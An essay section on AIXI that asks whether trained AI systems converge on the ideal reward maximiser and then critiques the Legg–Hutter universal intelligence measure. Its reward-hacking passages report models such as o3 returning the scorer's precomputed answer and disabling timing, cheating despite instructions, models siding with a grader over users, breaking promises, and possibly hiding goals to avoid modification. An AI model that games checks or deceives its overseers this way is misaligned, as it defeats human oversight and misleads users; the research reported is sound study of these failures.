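A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay that defends using the theory in safety research, raises a different objection. The commenter argues that AIXI is of limited use because it assumes that designers can give an agent any goal they like. The essay's author replies that AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from, and that a bad prior could leave it permanently convinced of a bizarre explanation. It might then appear to pursue some other goal. This reply extends the theory to agents with false beliefs about reward, but not to trained systems that have stopped aiming at reward altogether, because AIXI aims at reward by definition.

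## Whether real systems come to resemble the ideal

Using AIXI to forecast how trained systems will behave requires evidence that these systems come to resemble it as they grow more capable. The founders of AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that Cole Wyeth helped to launch in July 2026, believe that reinforcement learning agents that keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful.

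The founders concede that they have not yet made this claim rigorous, and that they are unsure how, or how closely, agents would converge. They don't know how best to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, or how limits on computing power interact with a preference for simple hypotheses. Wyeth provisionally defends a more modest position, that AIXI is the simplest model that can capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

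A commenter on the announcement separates two claims:

- Theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI.
- Popular training methods, applied to ever more capable systems over ever longer tasks, produce such a sequence.

The commenter finds it plausible that a sequence of agents converging to AIXI exists, but sees little reason to believe that training produces one. Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version of AIXI already provides such a sequence, but theorists can define sequences that converge to almost anything, including one of ever more capable agents that care only about collecting coins. Something in training would have to favour the sequence that leads to AIXI. The main candidates are the disadvantages of incoherent preferences and the effect of reward itself.

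### The coherence argument

Suppose a commuter prefers the bus to the bicycle, the bicycle to the tram, and the tram to the bus. A dealer who knows this can charge $1 to swap the commuter's tram ticket for a bicycle, $1 to swap the bicycle for a bus ticket, and $1 to swap that for the original tram ticket. The commuter ends up $3 poorer and no better off. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the basis of an argument that capable agents will become expected utility maximisers:

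1. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Exploitation is costly enough that capable agents, or the processes that train them, will remove its causes.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Such an agent resembles the ideal closely enough for theorems about the ideal to apply.

The step from the axioms to expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, and it is less controversial than the other steps. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the theorem to agents like AIXI by treating complete histories as the outcomes the agent ranks.

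An agent may violate the axioms merely because it can't rank some options. Suppose a commuter can't rank the bus against the bicycle, even when the bus comes with a free coffee. A dealer might persuade the commuter to swap the bus with coffee for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the bus without coffee. The commuter can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one already given up, which doesn't require ranking the bus against the bicycle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen (2023), who proposed a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such money pumps.

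The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that capable agents would have enough reason to become coherent. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, he argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent that nobody tries to exploit loses nothing by being exploitable, and it could use its computing time for its work instead of for making its preferences coherent.

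Training might also teach a system to refuse gambles that a maximiser of expected value would accept. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes one such system, whose reward function punishes it for taking too great a risk of killing someone, however much good the action might do. The system might still maximise expected reward, so the example is stronger evidence against convergence on one particular goal than against convergence on AIXI.

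Even if every agent became coherent, knowing this might help very little in predicting its behaviour. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. The robot maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to every other history. Any fixed policy likewise maximises expected utility for some utility function, if utility can depend on the complete history.

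Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made the related argument in 2019 that whether behaviour counts as coherent depends on what preferences are allowed to be about. Someone who pays for a ride on a miniature railway ends up back at the station with less money. This looks like a money pump if preferences can only be about where people end up, but not if they can also be about the ride.

### Momentum or fitness

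Ngo traces much of the disagreement to a more general attitude, which he named "realism about rationality" in 2018. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, which is mass times velocity, so physicists can calculate it exactly and prove theorems about it. Ngo suspects intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

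AIXI's formula does not settle whether real systems will come to resemble the ideal. Ngo does not count brute-force approaches like AIXI as simple and powerful theories of intelligence, just as he would not count physics as a simple and powerful theory of biology. He later restated the central question as how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people worry about.

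Ngo recalls a friend arguing that contradictory preferences would break his thought processes if someone scaled his mind up far enough. He replied that a much smarter mind might still be as oddly modular as a human one, and that there may be no canonical way to scale a mind up. If so, minds do not all approach the same limit as they become more intelligent, and theorems about one limit need not apply to agents approaching another.

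Ngo's main evidence is that intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks. He admits that he was explaining his position more than justifying it. The analogy with fitness also leaves some room for theory. Population geneticists cannot derive a finch's fitness from its anatomy, but they can prove useful results about what happens when one variant is fitter than another.

Another sceptic complained that research on idealised agents had persistently failed to yield testable predictions about real systems. Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without extra training, and that they apparently are. This result supports the comparison between language models and Solomonoff's predictor, but does not show whether such models choose actions as AIXI does.

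### Preferences and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether larger language models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

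P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the commuter's, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less willing to accept having their preferences reversed, which resembles the way some idealised agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not mean present models resist changes.

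The coherence argument predicted most of these trends, but the simpler explanation that larger models are better at reproducing consistent patterns in their training text would have predicted them too. One result fits the ideal badly, which is that larger models discounted future money more like people, who tend to discount hyperbolically. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $100 today to $150 next month, because the later payment is worth only $75 to it. But if both payments are a year further off, it prefers to wait for the $150. Once the year has passed, it will change its mind and prefer the $100. An agent with a constant discount factor would never reverse its preference in this way.

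Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They took 100 of the same outcomes and used a language model to write six variants of each, three with less of whatever makes the outcome desirable and three with more. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

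| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a score of 58.6% would mean that each step went the right way about 91% of the time. But the largest model was not the most coherent, and even the smallest model, when allowed to reason before answering, was more coherent than either of the larger ones without reasoning. These results fit bounded optimality better than the idea that coherence simply comes with scale, because under bounded optimality the quality of a choice depends on how much useful computation the agent can do before making it.

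Rewording a choice can change which option language models pick. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 82 models that faced a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. Expected utility theory gives no reason for the difference. Psychologists have found framing effects in people for decades, so the view that models imitate human text would have predicted some effect of this kind.

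A model may also give coherent answers about its preferences without being motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, which correctly predicted 94.4% of other choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

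When Zhou and Ackerman instead told the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. An ideal agent would have used that spare ability to win a prize it valued. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some prizes, since they wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. The fitted utilities therefore describe how models answer a certain kind of question, and may not be goals in the sense the theory requires.

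### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If capable systems come to resemble an ideal agent pursuing the wrong goal, they should err in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by dividing models' errors into bias (the error of the average answer) and variance (the scatter around that average).

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is 12, and its average squared error is 8, with 4 from bias and 4 from variance. Its "error-incoherence", the share of the error that comes from variance, is 50%. A better model that answers 9 half the time and 12 the other half has an average squared error of 2.5, but 2.25 of this is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

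Hägele and colleagues ran at least 30 trials per question, using similar measures for science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across four kinds of model, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In larger versions of the open model Qwen3, errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, although this second trend was noisy.

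They also trained networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, they came closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The networks apparently learned the right objective sooner than they learned to minimise it reliably over many steps.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had predicted in 2023 that behaviour would become less coherent as intelligence increased. Bounded optimality also allows for inconsistent errors, since the best program for a limited machine can still make many of them. But critics dispute what the measurements mean. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. The numerical example supports this objection, because the second model's answers are closer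 both to the truth and to each other. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested would also fit the results.

The experiments also leave out badly specified objectives, the case that most worries theorists of AIXI. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where the training objective was probably close to the intended one. They expect that when designers specify the objective badly, that mistake will cause most of the remaining errors as other sources of error shrink. So a system could come to pursue the wrong objective competently even if most of its errors on well-specified tasks were random.

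### Reward hacking

Badly specified objectives are common in practice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, gives examples. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. When evaluators asked o3 whether the plan matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times.

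The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task where it could see the scoring program. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures from METR in which o3 cheated on another task in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 attempts for each version, that increase could easily be chance.

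Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training a model on overt reward hacking made it more likely to misbehave in other situations. This suggests that learning to cheat on tests can lead models to misbehave more widely.

Ring and Orseau predicted something like this in 2011 with their delusion-box argument, but people could have predicted reward hacking without AIXI. Engineers had seen simple game-playing programs exploit badly designed scores, and anyone who assumes that training strengthens whatever earns a high score would expect the same. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It was apparently repeating a kind of behaviour that had earned reward during training.

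### Reward as a goal and reward as a cause

Alex Turner based an objection to the convergence thesis on this difference. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a travel assistant would rather have its log show an on-time arrival than get the commuter to work on time.

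Turner argues that common training methods will not produce such an agent by default. The network acts, and the training algorithm then strengthens the computations that led to high reward. Reward therefore shapes what the network learns but need not become one of its goals. In an example that OpenAI found and MIRI describes, a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several AI models became fixated on creatures. The reward had given them a habit of mentioning goblins rather than a desire for reward.

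Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, and accepts that AIXI maximises reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he adds that in nearly all observed cases of reward hacking, the system completes a task in an unintended way rather than trying to control the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude into rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

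He has also conceded that training could strengthen a language model's thoughts about getting reward, because language models have already learned about reward from their training text when reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 he thought that networks would form their goals before they learned what reward was. A commenter on the later essay thinks this has partly happened, since models like o3 seem to aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what the user intended.

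A more direct test followed in July 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
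2. They trained a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The experiment used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test. For a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

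Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely become more obedient in general.

These results are the best evidence so far that training can move a model towards AIXI's concern with reward, and Turner's original argument gave little reason to expect them. They come from one training run, before any safety training, and the trend varied across tasks. The test also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

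Turner has set stricter conditions for conceding that ordinary training produces a reward optimiser. The system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without special instructions or training to do so, and try to influence the reward signal itself. An example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the same research, comes close to the first condition. A user asks a model for a random odd number, and the model notices a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers and answers 4. But this is only one example, and the model does not tamper with the grader.

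### Whether real training poses AIXI's problem

In a 2026 discussion, Wyeth answered Turner by pointing to where training is heading. Models today receive no reward while they work for users, but developers want systems that keep learning during tasks that last weeks. Such a system might receive many rewards during a single task, and developers might show it those rewards directly. It would then have a strong incentive to pursue reward across a very wide range of situations. Wyeth argues that networks are worrying only because they generalise well, and that this should lead them to behave something like AIXI. He also asks why, if a change of date could make a system abandon reward for another goal, the same change would not ruin its abilities too.

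One possible reply is that training treats the two kinds of error differently. A system with false beliefs will usually lose reward, so training tends to correct it. A system that secretly has a goal other than reward, and earns reward only to avoid correction, may lose no reward until its situation changes. Wyeth takes this possibility somewhat seriously, and says he is still confused about whether such a system would stop pursuing reward once it reflected on its own nature.

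The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement doubts that developers are trying to solve AIXI's problem. Developers use reward as a signal to elicit the behaviour they want, so they would regard a system that collects reward as AIXI does, but ignores what the signal was meant to convey, as a failure. The commenter thinks the real problem is closer to an assistance game, and that AIXI does not solve that game.

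On this view, developers keep using present methods because these convey their intentions fairly well. Pretraining makes it easier to predict how a model will generalise, short episodes make its behaviour easier to judge, and a relatively secure reward channel makes cheating harder. Developers would adopt longer tasks and continual learning only if they could still get the behaviour they wanted. The commenter would find the convergence thesis more interesting if someone could describe a series of systems that get steadily better at understanding what people want, until one suddenly ignores the signal, as AIXI would.

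A system can drift further than this objection assumes while still appearing to satisfy its developers. The late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions might have concluded that it was honest. The objection is still right that developers can change the training process when they dislike the result, which AIXI's theorems leave out. Whether agents converge on AIXI therefore depends partly on whether developers notice the convergence and decide to stop it.

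## The Legg–Hutter measure as a definition of intelligence

AIXI could help to define intelligence even if no real system ever resembles it. A definition only has to specify what makes one system more intelligent than another, and AIXI could mark the top of the scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a definition, which they wanted to apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. IQ would be unsuitable because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines keeps changing.

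### From expert definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. In nearly all of them, intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with an outside world. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal. It also has to learn and adapt, which implies that it does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

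They deliberately left any list of mental abilities out of this definition. A statement signed by 52 experts had listed several, including reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, since a machine might succeed by means that people lack.

To make their definition exact, Legg and Hutter had to decide what counts as a goal. If designers built the goal into the agent, each agent could have only one, and explaining goals in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward, as animal trainers do. The environment determines what earns reward, and the agent has to learn what that is.

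The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit on reward makes a discount factor unnecessary. With a constant factor of 0.95, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and any horizon the theorist chooses is too short for some tasks.

Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so they cannot all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and one of their examples helps to explain why. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks a player "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. After 12 rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, so a less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might survive.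 Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, even though this sometimes leads to disaster.

The resulting formula is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence. Most of its terms correspond to a phrase in the informal definition.

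| Term | Meaning | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy | "an agent's" |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the policy can expect in environment μ | "ability to achieve goals" |
| Σ(μ ∈ E) | A sum over the set E of all permitted environments | "in a wide range of environments" |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program on the reference machine | None |

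The informal definition does not mention simplicity, so the weight has no counterpart in it. Legg and Hutter base the weight on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is preferable. They observe that IQ tests already reward people for using this principle, by counting the simplest continuation of a sequence as correct. This shows that the weight has some basis in ordinary ideas of intelligence, but a theorist could accept the informal definition in full and choose different weights.

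The Legg–Hutter measure weights environments by complexity, which is not the same as difficulty. An extremely complicated environment could give full reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter use complexity because an agent needs a hypothesis about its whole environment before it can tell which parts matter.

Legg and Hutter expect the formula to rank familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A program that recorded which actions had earned reward after each observation would score higher. They are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below them.

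### Why AIXI scores highest

The weights in this formula are the ones AIXI starts with. An agent's score is therefore its expected reward under the universal prior, which is what AIXI maximises. No agent can score higher than AIXI if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. In his thesis, Legg says the measure came from an attempt to "turn the problem around". He reasoned that if AIXI was an optimally intelligent machine, the theory behind it might provide a way to measure intelligence.

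AIXI thus ranks first because of how Legg and Hutter built the scale. Citing its score as evidence that AIXI is intelligent, or that the scale is right, would be circular. The independent support for the scale comes from the psychologists' definitions of intelligence, and it is weakest for the term in the measure that has no counterpart in those definitions.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

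Suppose that only two environments count, a guessing game with complexity 2 and a board game with complexity 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5), or about 0.031. Agent A earns 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the board game, while agent B earns 0.7 and 1.0. Their scores are

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 = 0.228

B: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.031 × 1.0 = 0.206

A scores higher, although B is only slightly worse at guessing and far better at the board game. But each game's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. A language with a built-in command for the board game would make that game simple to describe, and might need a longer program for the guessing game.

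| Reference machine | Complexity of guessing game | Complexity of board game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.272 |

Each agent behaves the same way in all three rows. Shortening the board game's program by one bit puts B ahead, and swapping the two complexities gives B about five times A's score.

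Legg and Hutter say that interpreters give some protection against the choice of machine, because translating between two machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. However, a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. A predictor can overcome a poor starting weight by collecting more data, but more data cannot correct the weights in the Legg–Hutter measure, because they are part of the score.

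In their 2015 paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter proved how far the dependence can go, using a version of the measure with discounted rewards and scores between 0 and 1:

- AIXI built with one machine can score almost as low as any agent can when a theorist measures it with another.
- For any given AIXI, some machine gives it a score close to 0 although other agents score close to 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine.

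The second result has a short proof. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. A theorist can give 99% of the weight to an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with a, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The other two results use the dogmatic priors that make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy.

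Their theorem on Pareto optimality also implies that if two policies ever choose differently in a situation both can reach, each does better than the other in some computable environment. A theorist can therefore rank either policy first by choosing a machine on which an environment that favours it is simple enough. This applies even to Legg and Hutter's comparison of Deep Blue with a simple learning program. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because both its behaviour and its rank depend on the machine.

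*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces the problem to the idea that intelligence belongs to software, which acts on the world only through an interpreter. Descartes thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body, and on this account AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. The comparison explains why the choice of interpreter matters so much, but the theorems do not depend on it.

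### Natural machines

One reply is that these machines are contrived, since nobody would choose a language with a short command for a world that punishes the agent for doing anything. Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the reference machine's own complexity, measured, for example, by its number of internal states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

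Legg later helped test this on a small scale. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls dependence on the machine perhaps "the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. The researchers tried one very simple programming language, and it produced a sensible ranking that held under minor changes to the language. They were encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked, but acknowledged it was only one data point.

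It is hard to define "natural" without already having a machine in mind. For example, a theorist might accept only machines that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short interpreter, and that can imitate the ordinary machine with an equally short one. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that this "just pushes the choice" back to which machine counts as ordinary.

Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing any universal machine as a starting point. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another and is more likely to move to machines that the present one can imitate with a short program. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those values would objectively measure how natural each machine is. Müller found that no such stable distribution exists.

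The reply from natural machines is still plausible when agents differ greatly in ability. An agent that acts at random would probably score below a capable learner with any language that programmers would think of using. The reply gives much less support for ranking two capable agents with different strengths, such as A and B.

### Machines that encode our world

A theorist could also choose a machine because it favours the world we live in. Its language would have short commands for common physical objects, human languages and everyday tasks, so environments like ours would get high weights. Genewein and colleagues describe changing the machine as a softer alternative to excluding irrelevant environments. They suggest that the practical remedy may be to collect a lot of data from interesting sources and train a predictor on it.

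*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes some progress towards this by describing test questions whose difficulty depends on complexity as measured by small language models. Because those models have learned from human text, what is simple for them is more likely to be simple for people. The paper acknowledges that its question generator works in English and is biased towards Western culture.

Accepting this reply means giving up part of what Legg and Hutter wanted. They described the measure as "in no way anthropocentric" and hoped that the theory of computation would make it independent of any culture or species. A machine that encodes our world makes the score more relevant to people by building some of their circumstances into it, and someone has to decide whose circumstances to include. If the third machine in the example has a command for the board game because its designer likes board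 games, B's victory partly reflects the designer's taste.

### Whether a definition has to be computable

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment μ, so no program can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that a program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

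The comparison with randomness answers the objection, since a concept can be useful even if nobody can measure it exactly. But the Legg–Hutter measure depends on the choice of reference machine in a way that randomness does not. Changing the machine does not change which infinite sequences are random, because the extra bits for the interpreter stop mattering as the sequence gets longer. Researchers testing for randomness are therefore all approximating the same ideal, while those testing for Legg–Hutter intelligence have to choose which of many ideals to approximate.

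### Lookup tables

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It could pass Turing's test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, yet few people would call it intelligent. The Legg–Hutter score depends only on behaviour, so an agent that looked up its actions in a table would score as highly as one that worked out the same actions by reasoning.

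Leike and Hutter showed that an agent using a lookup table can come as close to AIXI's score as desired. The table stores what AIXI would do for the first k steps. After that the agent acts arbitrarily, because the remaining rewards count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.95, 90 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each step can bring one of two percepts, the table needs about 10^27 entries. The table exists as a mathematical object, but no program can be relied on to compute its entries.

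Legg and Hutter accept that a table with a high score would be intelligent by their definition. They say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, since it could solve a huge range of problems either way. John Searle argued in his Chinese room thought experiment that someone could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects what the system can do.

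This position is reasonable if we want to know what a machine will achieve, but less satisfactory if we want to know why it succeeds, because "intelligence" would then be only a name for its success. The table also shows a practical difference in the resources needed to produce the behaviour, which the score does not measure.

### The cost of computing

Many definitions of intelligence mention limited time or resources. Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. A smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person.

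The rat example is a good argument against dividing an agent's score by the size of its brain, but it doesn't address delay. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent thinks. A chess program that always found the right move, but far too late for any real game, would get full marks.

The Legg–Hutter measure could account for computation time without making efficiency part of the definition if the environment continued while the agent calculated, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality. The measure would then score a program and a machine together, and slowness would matter only where it reduced reward. AIXI would no longer have the highest score, because no machine can run it.

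### Reward as the only goal

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that defining intelligence as reward maximisation overvalues greedy agents, which take the most they can at every stage. The objection is fair for definitions that judge each action by its immediate reward, but the Legg–Hutter measure counts total reward. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing and a larger reward for sliding down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting, so an agent that considers only the next reward scores lower than one that plans.

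Another of Chen's objections, which is harder to answer, is that scores can reflect what agents want as well as what they can do. When people and machines play the same puzzle, the machine may be designed solely to get a high score, while a person may care more about enjoying the game. In an extreme case from Leike and Hutter's paper, the lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same knowledge and planning as AIXI to get as little reward as possible. It ranks below an agent that acts at random, although a designer could turn it into AIXI by reversing the sign of its goal.

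Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing any objective, but say that nobody could then observe its intelligence. Their measure is therefore better described as measuring how well an agent pursues reward than how well it could pursue other goals. They also admit that the framework would become meaningless if an agent fully controlled its own reward, since it could award itself the maximum. They would prefer a separate system to interpret the state of the world and issue the reward, but included it in the environment to keep the formula simple.

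### Simplicity and what matters to people

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A 100-bit program is only about 12 characters long. The exact cut-off is open to question, because the number of environments can nearly double with each extra bit, offsetting much of the fall in weight. But the weights add up to at most 1, so for every machine there is some length beyond which all the remaining environments together count for less than 1%.

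The environments that people care about may well count for little in the Legg–Hutter score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues point out that comparing a trained system with AIXI is unfair unless AIXI has received the same data. This is a good defence of AIXI, but it does not make driving count for more in the score.

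In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague, and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They agree that simplicity may be relevant when comparing algorithms that differ in computational complexity, but call its broader relevance to decision making "obscure". They also note that machine learning researchers have defended Occam's razor on practical grounds, without assuming that the truth is simple.

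Legg and Hutter's formula defines simplicity exactly once someone has chosen a machine. They also have a good argument for unequal weights of some kind, since weights on an infinite list of environments can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero. Equal weights would cause a different problem even on a finite list. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods do equally well when their results are averaged evenly over every possible problem of certain kinds. When critics cite these theorems, Legg and Hutter reply that their weights are not equal. The ranking of agents therefore depends on the weights, and neither argument shows that the weights should follow program length.

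### What the definition can do

Whether these objections rule out the measure as a definition of intelligence depends on what a definition is for. Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that an exact replacement for an everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. Carnap judged a replacement by whether it was similar enough to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful.

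The Legg–Hutter measure is partly successful as a definition of intelligence. It states exactly what separates a general agent from a specialist like Deep Blue, but it defines a different concept of intelligence for each reference machine. Chen objects that definitions based on success in many environments are too broad, since tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect several species. But the measure assigns degrees of intelligence, and a tardigrade would presumably fail at most of the games a computer could generate.

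The Legg–Hutter measure is less suitable for ranking systems. Researchers can estimate scores by testing agents in a sample of environments, but which of two capable agents scores higher may depend on the machine that generated the sample. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* doubts that anyone will prove interesting general properties of the measure that do not depend on the choice of machine.

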